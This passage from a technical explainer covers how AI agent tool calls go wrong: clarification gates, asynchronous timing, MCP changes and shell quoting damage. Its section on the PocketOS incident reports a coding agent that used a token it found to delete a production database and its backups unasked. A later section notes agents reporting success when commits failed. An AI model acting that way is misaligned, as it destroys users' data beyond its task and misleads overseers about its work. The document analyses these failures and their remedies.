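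In one study, five models each attempted 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. They attempted each task under six methods, for 1,800 runs in all. Under four of the methods, the agent had to act and could not ask a question. The agents never chose a wrong tool, but under these four methods they acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs. Giving the agent a list of retrieved candidates made no difference.

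The errors were concentrated in a few types of task. When the correct calendar event depended on a date or on which event was the latest, the four methods failed in 90% to 100% of runs. With shared names they failed in 20%, and with similar document versions, customer accounts or near-duplicate records they didn't fail at all. Some tasks had no single right answer, so an agent that had to act would always get them wrong. The overall failure rate of about a quarter therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks and isn't an estimate for ordinary office work.

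The two remaining methods add a gate before the tool call. In its general form, the gate scores each candidate record on how well it fits the user's words, and allows the call only if the best score exceeds a threshold τ and beats the second-best by more than a margin δ. Otherwise, the agent asks the user a question, such as whether they mean Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. In the experiment, the models were prompted to compare the candidates, without a separately calibrated score.

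Both gates eliminated wrong-record actions, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74–75% to 31.7% with one gate and 26.0% with the other. Suresh Babu and Indukuri present this as a trade of completion for safety and report that neither gate led to an unnecessary question. However, they count a question as unnecessary only if a single record plausibly fits the request. The more lenient gate prevented action in 68.3% of runs. These included only about 8% of all runs in which the right record was impossible to identify. In the other 60%, a correct answer existed, and the agents that had to act usually found it.

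### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, it was working on a task in staging, a test copy of the system.

The agent ran into a mismatch of credentials. It then found an access token on the user's machine and sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's reply to the incident, reproduces the request. Its core is one command with one argument:

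`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that an AI agent deleted the production database, which customers rely on, and all volume-level backups (a volume is a unit of storage). The command was well formed, the token was valid, and Railway's service did what the command specified.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent's later explanation of two errors. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments shared the volume. It also wrote "you never asked me to delete anything" and said it had decided on the deletion on its own to fix the credentials.

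The first error is one of scope, like emailing the wrong Alex. It would have been just as destructive if Crane had asked for the staging volume to be deleted. The second is a decision nobody requested, and it would have been wrong even if the volume had belonged to staging alone. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) similarly distinguishes wrong parameters from unjustified interpretations of a task. Its example of the latter is an agent that pays overdue tickets when the user only asked it to "handle" a request.

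The two errors would have needed different checks. Neither the agent nor a person reading the call could tell from the volume's identifier which environment it belonged to. If the command had also required the environment's name, Railway could have compared "staging" with its own records and refused the call. But that check would still have let the agent delete a real staging volume, even if no one wanted it deleted. To catch the unrequested deletion, someone would have had to compare the call with the task.

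The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it made the call, because the agent wrote it afterward, like the apology in the OpenClaw case. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. Wang cites experiments from 2023 in which models' explanations left out factors that had demonstrably influenced their answers. The agent may have assumed that the volume belonged to staging, or it may never have considered the question and produced the assumption later as a plausible reason. Its reasoning from just before the call would be better evidence, though still partial. The claim that nobody asked for a deletion is better supported, because Railway's account agrees and any such instruction would be in the conversation.

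The token was also a cause. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane as saying that PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to the whole account, and writes that Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make it obvious which one to choose.

*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane announced on 27 April that PocketOS had recovered its data. At that point, the outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. At the time, users could undo a deletion made through the dashboard for 48 hours, but one made through the programming interface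 took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both. The delay helps with either of the agent's errors if someone notices the deletion in time.

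## How asynchronous calls get repeated, reordered or dropped

A call with the right values can reach the right tool and still do the wrong thing because of when it runs. The model waits for the result of a synchronous call before it continues, but with an asynchronous call it carries on and deals with the result later.

Most harnesses make synchronous calls, as Feng, Mao and colleagues explain in *Concurrency without Model Changes* (2026). In the standard interface between model and harness, each result must directly follow its call in the conversation. This keeps events in order but wastes time, since three ten-second lookups take thirty seconds even if they're independent. Timing errors can still occur, because a service may keep working after the harness stops waiting.

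### Replies that arrive too late

The double refund from the shop example could unfold like this:

```
 0 s   The harness sends the call: refund 4000 cents on order 1182.
 2 s   The service refunds €40, then waits for its accounting system.
30 s   The harness stops waiting and gives the model a timeout error.
31 s   The service sends its reply, which the harness discards.
40 s   The model writes the call again.
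42 s   The service refunds another €40.
```

At 30 seconds, the harness cannot distinguish this case from one in which the request never arrived. An error that reads "Refund failed" would therefore be a guess, and it would invite a retry. "No reply within 30 seconds, the refund may have gone through" gives the model a reason to look up the order before retrying.

Engineers classify ways of handling a missing reply by how many times the action can run. Under at-most-once execution, the harness sends the request once and never repeats it, so the refund happens once or not at all. Under at-least-once execution, it repeats the request until a reply arrives, so the refund happens once or several times. Exactly-once execution means the refund takes effect a single time, even if the network loses messages.

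Retrying a request when no reply comes is fine for looking up an order but bad for refunding one, because the first request may have already succeeded. Suppose the network loses one message in 100, independently of the others. Without retries, one refund in 100 never happens. With a single retry, a refund fails only if the network loses both requests, which happens one time in 10,000. But in about one case in 100, the first request arrives and its reply doesn't, so the retry pays the customer a second time.

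A thought experiment called the two generals problem shows that more confirmations can't remove the uncertainty. Two generals camp on opposite sides of a valley that the enemy holds. They win only if they attack together, and their messengers have to cross the valley, where the enemy may capture them. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived either.

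No finite exchange helps, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose some scheme works, meaning that both generals attack if every messenger gets through, and that they either both attack or both stay put whichever messengers the enemy captures. Take the working scheme with the fewest messages. It must have at least one, because otherwise the second general would never learn when to attack. The sender of the last message gets no answer to it, so he attacks whether or not it arrives. The other general must then attack too, even if the message never reaches him. The generals can therefore drop the last message and still have a working scheme, which contradicts the assumption that they started with the shortest one.

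The harness and the refund service are in the same position. No number of acknowledgements can make both sides certain of what happened and certain that the other side has the same information. But the shop only needs the refund to happen once, and the service can ensure this by itself if it recognises repeated requests, for example by an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same across retries. The harness can then resend the request until a reply arrives. Systems that advertise exactly-once execution usually work this way, so a request may arrive several times but takes effect only once.

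### Parallel calls that depend on each other

Many models can write several calls in one response. Say the customer has moved, and the model writes one call to update the address on order 1182 and another to print a shipping label. The harness starts both at once:

```
0.0 s   The harness starts update_address and create_label.
0.2 s   create_label reads the old address.
0.5 s   update_address saves the new address.
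0.8 s   Both tools return "ok".
```

The parcel goes to the old address, although each call was correct and each tool reported success. The label tool had to run after the first call took effect, but nothing in its arguments shows this. If the harness had run the calls one at a time, in the order the model wrote them, the label would have been right.

Model interfaces often don't specify the order in which parallel calls should run. Feng and colleagues report that some providers encourage developers to run these calls at the same time, but don't specify what should happen if one call fails or two calls touch the same data. Other providers only imply through their example code that calls should run one at a time. The harness developer therefore decides how the calls run, and the model may have no information about that decision when it groups calls.

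Feng and colleagues built AsyncFC, a layer between the model and the tools that makes the order of calls explicit. By default, it runs all calls in the order in which the model wrote them. Developers can add a note to each tool about the data it reads and writes, and AsyncFC then lets calls overlap if they don't conflict. Here the first tool writes the address and the label tool reads it, so the label has to wait. If the address update fails, AsyncFC cancels the label and tells the model which call failed and which was cancelled, while unrelated calls continue. This protection depends on the notes being correct, so the original error returns if a developer forgets to note that the label tool reads the address.

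### Late results and changed instructions

A late reply can also end up with the wrong call:

```
 0 s   The model asks how much of order 1182 is refundable.
30 s   The harness stops waiting.
35 s   The model asks the same about order 1190.
36 s   The reply about order 1182 arrives: "€120".
       The harness passes it on as the answer about order 1190.
```

When a lookup times out and the harness sends a second one, a late reply to the first can be mistaken for the answer to the second if the harness assumes that the next reply answers the latest call. Call identifiers prevent this. In MCP, the client gives each request an ID and the server copies the ID into its reply. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from the protocol, also restated the rule that a client must not reuse the ID of a request that has no response yet. The first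 lookup's ID therefore stays reserved after the timeout, and the harness can match the late reply to the right call. Each request also has its own response stream, according to *Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which specifies how MCP messages travel over the web.

Identifiers help only if every program on the way back keeps them. An easy second safeguard is to have the tool repeat the order number in its result. If a model looks up order 1190 and gets back "order 1182: €120 refundable", it can detect the mismatch without help from the harness.

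Matching replies correctly doesn't help when the user changes the instruction while a call is running:

```
 0 s   The user asks for a €40 refund on order 1182.
 3 s   The harness sends the call, and the service puts it in a queue.
10 s   The user changes the amount to €30.
12 s   The model writes a call for €30.
15 s   The service refunds €40 and then €30.
```

The customer receives €70. The right response depended on the state of the first call. If the €40 refund was still in the queue, the shop could have withdrawn it. If it had already gone through, the model should have told the user so instead of issuing a second refund.

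The standard interface has no place for a user's message between a call and its result. If one arrives then, the harness can hold it until the result comes back, which is safe if the user is changing the refund amount but bad if the user is saying "stop". Or it can insert a temporary result, such as "refund of €40 still pending", and pass the message on immediately. The model can then ask about the pending refund or try to cancel it, though a cancellation may come too late.

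### What models do while they wait

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models cope with delayed results. It combined 358 tasks from two existing benchmarks into 712 sets of two or three. When a model called a tool, the test environment replied that the result wasn't available yet. The model could then work on another task and return to the first one later.

Of the 19 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4.1 did best, getting 38% of the sets right. GPT-5 got 31%. Scores were higher when the same kind of test returned results immediately, so the delay itself caused part of the difficulty. Weaker models often wrote a task's next call without waiting for the previous result, and sometimes made up the values that result should have supplied. In the shop, such a model might order a return label and email the customer a tracking number before the label exists.

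The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A set counted as correct only if it reached the right final state and the sequence of calls matched the reference for every task. GPT-4.1 reached the right final state in 65% of the sets, so many of its failures came only from making a different sequence of calls. The score also mixes timing errors with ordinary ones such as wrong arguments. Frequent switching between tasks didn't help by itself, which may be the more useful result. Some small models switched often and still scored badly because they lost track of which call was waiting for which result.

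AsyncFC does this bookkeeping for the model. As soon as the model writes a call, AsyncFC returns a placeholder, a name that stands for the future result. The model can use the placeholder as an argument in its next call, and AsyncFC substitutes the real value once it exists. In the return label example, the model would write the placeholder where the tracking number belongs instead of inventing one. If the model needs to read the actual value before it can continue, it calls a function that waits for the result. Otherwise, AsyncFC adds finished results to the conversation between the model's turns.

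How much time this can save depends on the task. Feng and colleagues give the greatest possible speed-up as

*R* = (*T*_LLM + *T*_tool) / max(*T*_LLM, *T*_cp)

where *T*_LLM is the time the model spends writing, *T*_tool is the total running time of all the tools, and *T*_cp is the running time of the longest chain of calls that depend on each other. Suppose the model writes for 10 seconds and the tools run for 20 seconds in total. A synchronous harness needs 30 seconds. If the longest chain takes 10 seconds, everything could finish in 10, for a speed-up of 3. If every call depends on the one before, the chain takes the full 20 seconds and the speed-up can't exceed 1.5. In the experiments, AsyncFC was 1.26 times as fast on web search tasks and 1.40 times as fast on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects, with no loss of accuracy.

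The drawback is that the model works as if its calls had already succeeded. A refund may fail after the model has written its final answer. AsyncFC then starts another turn so that the model can react, but the user may already have read that the money is on its way. For actions like refunds, a harness could hold back the answer until all pending calls finish, though this would lose some of the time saved.

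### MCP after sessions

Before July 2026, an MCP client began with a handshake, in which client and server agreed on the protocol version and the optional features each side supported. The server could also issue a session ID, which the client attached to every later request. Large services run many copies of the same server, and a session tied the client to the copy that held its data. Under the new version, each request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy can handle any request, according to Model Context Protocol.

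A second problem was that nobody had settled how long a session lasted. Alexander found that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one from launch until the user quit. If a server had tied a shopping basket to the session, ChatGPT would have lost the basket before the next call, and all conversations in such a desktop application would have shared it. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes how two conversations could share state on one server this way, letting instructions from one influence the other.

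Handles, the identifiers that replaced sessions, avoid this confusion. Alexander gives the example of several agents researching products for one order. They need to share a basket, but each needs its own browser. A session would have made them share both or neither, but with handles the coordinating model can give them all the same basket and each a separate browser.

Few servers had to change. In a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, 90% made no use of the session ID and only 2.5% stored application data under it. A language model classified the servers, so the percentages are approximate.

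The drawback is the extra copying. Alexander acknowledges that the model may get the identifier slightly wrong, or that compaction may remove it from the conversation. On the first problem, he argues that models already copy file paths and similar identifiers reliably. This fits the finding by Guo and colleagues that frontier models copy random text almost flawlessly.

His answer to the second is weaker. He argues that compaction would hurt under sessions too, because the model would lose its record of what was in the basket. But with a working session, the model could still call `checkout` and buy the right things without that record. Without the handle, it can't refer to the basket at all. It may well create a new basket, add the item the user mentioned last and check out. Those calls would all succeed, even though the earlier items were left in the old basket.

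However, a handle is part of the saved conversation, so it survives an application restart. Session IDs were mostly lost in a restart, because almost no clients resumed an old session.

Server developers can limit the damage from a lost or miscopied handle. Alexander recommends handles that carry no meaning, so that models are less likely to try guessing them, and suggests a tool that lists existing baskets, so a model can find one it has lost track of. If a basket has expired, the server should report that plainly, because a vague "invalid argument" error tends to lead to useless retries. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that one user's handle should never open another user's basket. That check wouldn't catch a mix-up between the same user's baskets.

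The harness is responsible for keeping the handle through compaction. MCP treats a handle as ordinary text and has no way to mark it as more important than the text around it. Alexander leaves such a marking to a future proposal.

The July version also removed a client's ability to reconnect after a broken connection and collect the messages it had missed. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, a broken response stream now loses the request, and the client has to send it again with a new ID. The server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but the shop's refund may already have gone out by then. The second request then arrives under a new ID, and nothing in the protocol identifies it as a repeat.

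TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". TinyFish sees the same risk of repeated effects when a server pauses a call to ask the user something, because the client resumes by resending the original call with the answer attached. If the server reserved stock before asking, it might reserve it again.

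### Long-running tasks in MCP

Some actions take longer than any reasonable timeout. For these, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* defines an optional extension in which the server responds to a tool call with a task ID, and the client polls for the status until the work is done. The server must save the task before returning the ID, so the client's first status request is sure to find it. A client that stores the ID can also resume polling after a crash. Because the client sends the status requests, the model doesn't have to copy the ID.

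This replaces a long wait with a series of short, harmless requests, but it doesn't protect the first exchange. If the network loses the reply that contains the task ID, the refund may be running, but the client can't check on it. Tasks began as an experimental feature of the main protocol, which had a request for listing existing tasks. When the developers moved tasks into the extension, they removed this request because, as Model Context Protocol explains, they couldn't restrict the list safely without sessions. The client has to check the order to see whether the refund has happened, or risk issuing a second one if it retries.

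A task's status label also doesn't reliably show whether the tool did what the model asked. `completed` includes tool calls that returned an error, such as a refund that the bank declined, so a harness that reports every completed task as a success would mislead the model. Each task may also have a lifetime, after which the server may mark it as `failed` and later delete it, even if the tool had already sent the money.

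## The view that a call must arrive exactly as sent or be refused

The main argument for exact delivery is that the damage a wrapper does to a command is predictable, while a model's mistakes vary from run to run. If a wrapper removes the quotation marks from a command once, it will remove them every time that command is sent, so whoever maintains the harness can find the fault once and fix it. Yang and colleagues make the most detailed case for exact delivery in their study of shell commands, which take the five-hop path from model to program.

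The goal is intent-execution correspondence, which means that the tool executes the action that the emitted call denotes. The tool's description determines what a call denotes. If the tool is described as a Bash shell, a command means what it would mean in Bash, and text that Bash can't parse counts as the model's error. A divergence is loud if the model gets back an error flag or a message about parsing or quotation marks, and silent if it gets back neither. One silent divergence can make later calls go wrong even if they arrive intact, because they build on its result.

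### Four ways to damage a command

Suppose the shop's assistant sends messages to customers through a command-line program called `notify`. A customer is getting a replacement lamp, and the model writes this in PowerShell:

```
notify --order 1182 --cc "" --text 'Your "Luna" lamp ships on %DATE%.
Please keep the old one until then.'
```

The empty value after `--cc` means nobody gets a copy. `%DATE%` is a placeholder that the shop's mail system later replaces with the shipping date. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways a hop can change a command, and this command is vulnerable to all of them.

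- Quote consumption: a second parse takes the quotation marks inside a value for its own and removes them. Windows PowerShell 5.1 does this when it starts an ordinary program, so the customer reads about a Luna lamp without the quotation marks. That's harmless here, but in program code, `console.log("test")` turns into `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable named `test`.
- Arity change: a hop drops an argument or splits it in two. PowerShell 5.1 drops the empty value after `--cc`, so `notify` takes the next word, `--text`, as the address for the copy, and the message itself becomes a stray extra word.
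- Re-expansion: a receiver interprets characters that should have stayed plain text. If `notify` is a batch file, Windows runs it through `cmd.exe`, an older command interpreter, which replaces `%DATE%` with today's date.
- Truncation: a hop cuts the command short. `cmd.exe` ends a command at the first line break, so the customer never sees the request to keep the old lamp.

Claude Code's Bash tool has a related problem on Windows, where it uses Git Bash. This version of the shell cuts off a quoted argument after about 8,000 characters and merges pairs of backslashes. The network folder `\\shop\labels` becomes `\shop\labels`, a folder on the local disk, so a command to delete old shipping labels could delete files from the wrong place without any error.

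Programmers have long struggled with this. In a blog post, Microsoft (2011) described hours spent finding a workable command line for a single program, because PowerShell and the program can each have their own rules for quotation marks.

### Recording what a hop received

To find the damage in a suspicious command, Yang and colleagues keep the harness's launch procedure but replace the program it launches with a witness, which records what arrives and executes nothing. Running the original command again might send a second refund, and the log doesn't show the damage because it contains only the text the model sent and the result that came back.

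For Bash, the witness is in a file that Bash reads before it starts on a command, set by `BASH_ENV`. The witness records the command and exits before Bash can run it. The command has already passed through the harness's wrapper by then, so the record includes any damage from the wrapper. For a Windows program, a stand-in replaces the program and records the list of arguments it receives. For a structured tool, the witness records the values that reach the tool's function.

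The receiver's own parser then shows whether the action changed. To test this step, two people labelled 115 pairs of sent and received texts and judged that in 35 of them both texts had the same effect. A plain text comparison and an AI judge that read the same texts each flagged 15 of those 35 pairs as changed. The parser's results matched the human labels on all 115 pairs.

The researchers also tested whether the method identifies the hop at fault. They took a path that delivered everything intact and 168 times introduced known faults at known hops. Only 30 of these changed what the target program received. The method identified the correct hop in all 30 cases and raised no alarm in the other 138.

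### How often commands change in practice

The main data come from six developers at one company, who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on Windows for 11 weeks. Their agents made 47,828 shell calls. The researchers labeled a call "exposed" if its text contains something that a hop could damage. A Bash call is exposed if it has at least 1,000 characters, a pair of backslashes, or a heredoc (a block of multi-line text inside a command).

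Of 7,491 exposed Bash calls, 12.0% changed on the way to the tool. With PowerShell included, 1,199 of 11,982 exposed calls changed, or 10.0%. The changed calls were about 2.5% of all 47,828 shell calls, which is a better guide to how often an ordinary command goes wrong. The risk is very uneven. Among Bash calls with a pair of backslashes, 67.0% changed, and every call of 8,000 characters or more did.

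Of the 663 calls with backslash damage that ran before the researchers installed their repair, 535 (80.7%) executed the wrong action without reporting an error. Commands that the wrapper had cut short did fail with an error, but the message misleadingly referred to the model's own text. Of the 426 Bash or Python parse errors in the sessions, the method traced 306 to valid commands that had been changed on the way to the tool, 84 to mistakes by the model, and 36 to a further interpreter that the command had started.

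After 162 of those 306 errors, the agents retried until the command went through, which took two to eight steps. They retried but gave up after another 30 errors and never retried after the other 114. Each call that finally succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as a single clean request.

The 12.0% figure is probably too low for these developers, because the researchers replayed every call through the shortest wrapper that Claude Code generates, and 231 of the 306 failures occurred only with the longer wrapper of the original session. But it may be much too high for other people. In Windows sessions from two outside developers, only 5 of 605 exposed calls changed for one and 2 of 52 for the other. The study is also a preprint from October 2026 and may not have been peer reviewed yet.

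On Linux, many harnesses pass the command to the shell as a single argument, and this seems to be safe. None of 161,214 calls from the outside developers' Codex sessions changed, nor did any of 4,012 calls from nine other developers. Linux commands changed only where the harness did something else with them first. The Terminus-2 harness types commands into a terminal as a person would, so a tab triggers autocomplete and an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. In public test runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness, 245 batches of keystrokes contained one of these hazards, and 186 of those batches changed.

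Structured tools had fewer problems, but when the researchers sent awkward values to 22 MCP servers, 10 of the servers changed at least one value. On Windows, a file-system server asked to write a file named `a:b` stored the content in a hidden part of a file named `a` and reported success.

### Rerouting a call or refusing it

Adding more quotation marks or backslashes, the obvious repair, often just moves the damage to the next parse. When Yang and colleagues put every argument back in quotation marks, they fixed only 3 of the 30 injected faults. Their own repair, INTACT, sends the command through a channel that the damaging hop doesn't parse.

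For Claude Code, INTACT writes the command to a file and passes the wrapper a short line that makes Bash read that file. The wrapper never handles the original text, so the backslashes survive. For PowerShell, INTACT can encode a script as a string without quotation marks or spaces, which PowerShell then decodes. If no such channel exists, as when PowerShell 5.1 builds the command line for another program, INTACT adds exactly the characters that the program's parser will remove. For example, it sends `print(\"hi\")` so that the program receives `print("hi")`.

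Some launches damage a command twice. Harnesses such as Aider append the model's text to PowerShell's own command line, so the wrapper changes the text first and the hand-over to the program changes it again. In the researchers' tests, 69 failures came from this path. Repairing only the wrapper fixed 31, repairing only the hand-over fixed none, and repairing both fixed all 69. A team that repaired the wrapper and still saw failures could easily blame the model for the rest.

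If INTACT cannot deliver a command intact, it refuses to run it and reports to the model what it didn't run and why. Multi-line commands under `cmd.exe` are the main example. Without a refusal, 30 of 31 such commands in one harness ran as an empty program. The strongest argument for exact delivery is that a refusal comes before anything has happened, while a command that loses its second line may already have changed something.

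To measure the benefit, the researchers built pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text, which triggers the damage in one version but not in the other. A pair is lost if an agent passes the harmless version and fails the hazardous one. The researchers then replayed the agent's recorded actions with the damaging hop repaired. Of the 173 lost pairs in which a hop had changed a call, 137 now passed. None of the 187 lost pairs without a changed call did, which is good evidence that the repair affects only the path. In most of the 36 pairs that still failed, the model had made a separate mistake or had given up after a misleading error.

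These numbers come from tasks the researchers wrote to trigger damage, so they don't predict how many everyday failures INTACT would prevent. In the company's own sessions, INTACT rerouted 3,577 calls, of which 227 would otherwise have changed. None of the rerouted calls that ran was altered, and the median delay was 4 milliseconds. A version that works with several other harnesses by standing in for the shell added 396 milliseconds.

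The same team defined the problem, built the benchmark and designed the repair, which now runs in a commercial desktop agent. Independent tests would be more convincing, and other people can run them because the team has released three versions of INTACT.

### Whether to blame the model or the path

Yang and colleagues took 102 failures from the company's sessions on which their two human labellers agreed. The labellers attributed 56 of them to the path. The researchers then gave the transcripts to AI judges, using three published methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure. The judge that read a whole transcript at once attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the model and none to the path.

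The other two methods did attribute failures to the path, but were only about as accurate as guessing. One was right 29 of the 49 times it did so and the other 25 of 45, when the path was at fault in 55% of the sample. The witness method found 54 of the 56 path failures and wrongly attributed a failure to the path once.

The judges ran on Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, and a current model might do better. A careful reader of the transcript could notice, for instance, that an error on line 40 of a 30-line command is a sign that the harness added something. But the transcript doesn't contain the received command, so any judge has to infer the damage from such clues.

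The sample is biased because the researchers drew it separately from each of their method's verdicts, so 56 of 102 isn't an estimate of how often the path is at fault. The count of 306 out of 426 parse errors is a better basis for an estimate, though it relies on the method being correct and covers only failures that produced a parse error.

Misplaced blame matters because people use transcripts to decide which model to buy and what to fix. In one experiment, 13 models had to save work with the version control program Git, under a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the harness appended it to PowerShell's command line, and the intended message was saved in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success anyway. Such losses also change models' scores. Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more of 135 multi-step tasks than Hermes-3, another open-weight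 model, when values travelled directly as JSON, but two fewer when they went through one of the PowerShell launches.

A model developer could object that a good coding model should account for how PowerShell mangles quotation marks. Under the definition of intent-execution correspondence, whether the model is at fault depends on the tool's description. If the description specifies plain PowerShell, the fault lies in the path from the model to the tool. With one added sentence about another program that parses the text first, the same failed command becomes the model's mistake.

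### What QuoteBench adds

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of that sentence on 56 tasks, such as writing an exact text to a file or renaming files with awkward names. The model gets one attempt to write a Bash command for each task, and a program checks the resulting files, data or Git history.

The researchers varied both what they told the model and how they ran its reply. They told the model either that Bash would run its reply directly or that the reply would first go inside double quotation marks in another command, `bash -c "..."`. They ran each reply both ways. Commands sent to a remote computer often go through an extra layer like this.

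Suppose the model writes `echo 'Refund: $40' > note.txt`. The single quotation marks protect the dollar sign, so the file contains "Refund: $40". With the extra layer, Bash receives this:

`bash -c "echo 'Refund: $40' > note.txt"`

Single quotation marks don't protect text when they are inside double ones. The outer shell treats `$4` as a variable, replaces it with its empty value, and passes on the rest. The file now contains "Refund: 0", and neither shell reports an error.

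The table shows the share of tasks that three of the eight models passed.

| | Not told, run directly | Not told, extra layer | Told, extra layer | Told, run directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 30.4% | 91.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.4% | 28.6% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 83.9% |

The extra layer lowered the pass rate of the same replies by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across all eight models, and by 28.6 to 57.1 points even on the tasks with harmless text. Telling the model about the layer recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points for six models but didn't help the other two.

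The extra layer breaks most of GPT-5.6 Sol's original commands, but the model makes up for it by writing different ones. Its score under matching conditions drops only from 94.6% to 91.1%, so testing only under those conditions makes the layer look almost harmless. Many of the rewritten commands depend on the layer, and when run directly, they pass only 55.4% of the tasks. A harness update that removed the layer would break many commands from a model that had adapted to it.

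PowerShell's developers ran into this kind of problem with a later experimental feature. According to the bug report *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes*, the feature fully fixed the passing of quotation marks and empty values on Unix-like systems but broke some calls to `cmd.exe`.

Repairing the path is easier and more reliable than describing it to the model. When Li and colleagues escaped each reply correctly as it entered the outer command, the result matched the direct run in all 448 cases (56 tasks for each of eight models). Putting the command in a temporary script worked just as well. Neither repair fixed the 33 commands that had failed when run directly. Describing the path also seems to require a strong model. Yang and colleagues tried it with three older open-weight models and found no consistent benefit.

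QuoteBench doesn't measure how common such layers are. Its researchers deliberately left the extra layer unescaped, and most results rest on a single reply per task. The layer is realistic, though. When the researchers sent the same replies through `ssh`, the usual program for running commands on another computer, seven of the eight models lost exactly as many points as with the original layer, and the eighth differed by one task.

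The problem also occurs outside the shell. Pasting a reply into a JSON field without escaping it lowered six models' scores by between 51.8 and 66.1 points, while using a proper JSON library did not lower them. This supports exact delivery, since ordinary existing software fixes the problem.

A smaller experiment shows that exact delivery can't fix mistakes a model makes when writing a call. Two models passed 25 of 36 attempts when writing structured operations, compared with 35 of 36 for ordinary Bash. The most common mistake was copying the markers around the text in the instructions into the text itself, and exact delivery would have preserved those markers.

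### Hashing the arguments at both ends

INTACT repairs a launch in advance, while a checksum tests each call as it arrives. The harness computes a short value from the arguments and sends it with the call. The tool computes the value again from the arguments it parsed, and refuses the call if the two values differ. A cryptographic hash function suits this because changing even one character gives a completely different value.

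The two ends first have to agree on how to write the arguments down, because JSON allows many spellings of the same data. `{"order_id": "1182", "amount": 40}` and `{"amount":40.0,"order_id":"1182"}` describe the same refund but have different hashes. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form, meaning one fixed spelling for each set of values. It removes spaces between elements, sorts the argument names, and writes numbers in a standard way. Both versions of the refund become:

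`{"amount":40,"order_id":"1182"}`

Items in a list keep their order, because the order may be meaningful. Duplicate argument names are forbidden. If the data fail any check, the receiver must abort the operation.

The canonical form can also hide a change. It treats numbers as JavaScript does, so it can't represent order 9007199254740993 from the earlier example. If the harness rounds the number before computing the hash, the tool gets the same hash for the wrong order, and the check passes. Accented letters can cause the opposite error. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the canonical form keeps the two distinct. If a program along the way converts one into the other, the tool rejects a customer's name that looks identical on screen.

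A hash check detects only changes made between the two points where programs compute the hashes. If the harness repairs a truncated call with a lenient parser before hashing it, the hash computed at the tool will still match. The first hash should therefore come from the model's finished output, and the second from the values the tool is about to use.

Shell commands are harder to check this way. The target program receives a list of words, not the line that the model wrote, so the two sides can't both hash that line. They could hash the list of words instead, but the harness would need a correct parser for the shell, and every command-line program would need a new check. Yang and colleagues' INTACT is therefore more practical for existing programs, since it needs no changes to them.

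### Rejecting edits to a changed file

Hashes also help when a call arrives intact but the thing it refers to has changed. Suppose the shop's assistant reads a price list, a colleague then corrects several prices by hand, and the assistant overwrites the corrections with its own version. The save command arrives exactly as sent, but it is based on an outdated copy.

*Orchestral AI* (2026), which presents a framework for building agents, describes an editing tool that stores a hash of each file the model reads. If the hash has changed when the model tries to edit the file, the tool rejects the edit and returns the message "File Modified Since Read" with an instruction to read the file again. The tool also rejects edits to files the model hasn't read.

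*Aegis OS* (2026) applies a similar check to several coding agents that each work on a private copy of a project. When an agent wants to save its work, the system compares three versions of each file: the one the agent started from, the current one, and the agent's own. If two agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, the system leaves the files unchanged and reports the conflicting line numbers.

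Comparing the full content of 1,000 files took 542 milliseconds. Trusting the modification time of files unchanged for more than two seconds cut this to 7 milliseconds but left a small gap. If an agent rewrites a file at the same length and then restores the old modification time, the comparison misses the edit and the system leaves it out when it saves.

Harness developers disagree about how strict an editing tool should be. In many coding agents, the model specifies the passage to replace and the new text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of 11 agent systems, found that one editing tool in OpenHands requires an exact match that occurs only once in the file, and otherwise returns an error. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, tries an exact match first, then ignores differences in spacing, then accepts approximate matches, and finally has a language model correct the edit. These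 fallbacks save the agent some retries, and most of the guesses may well be right. But if a price list has two nearly identical rows, an approximate match could change the wrong one, while a tool that required an exact match would reject the edit.

### Keyed signatures

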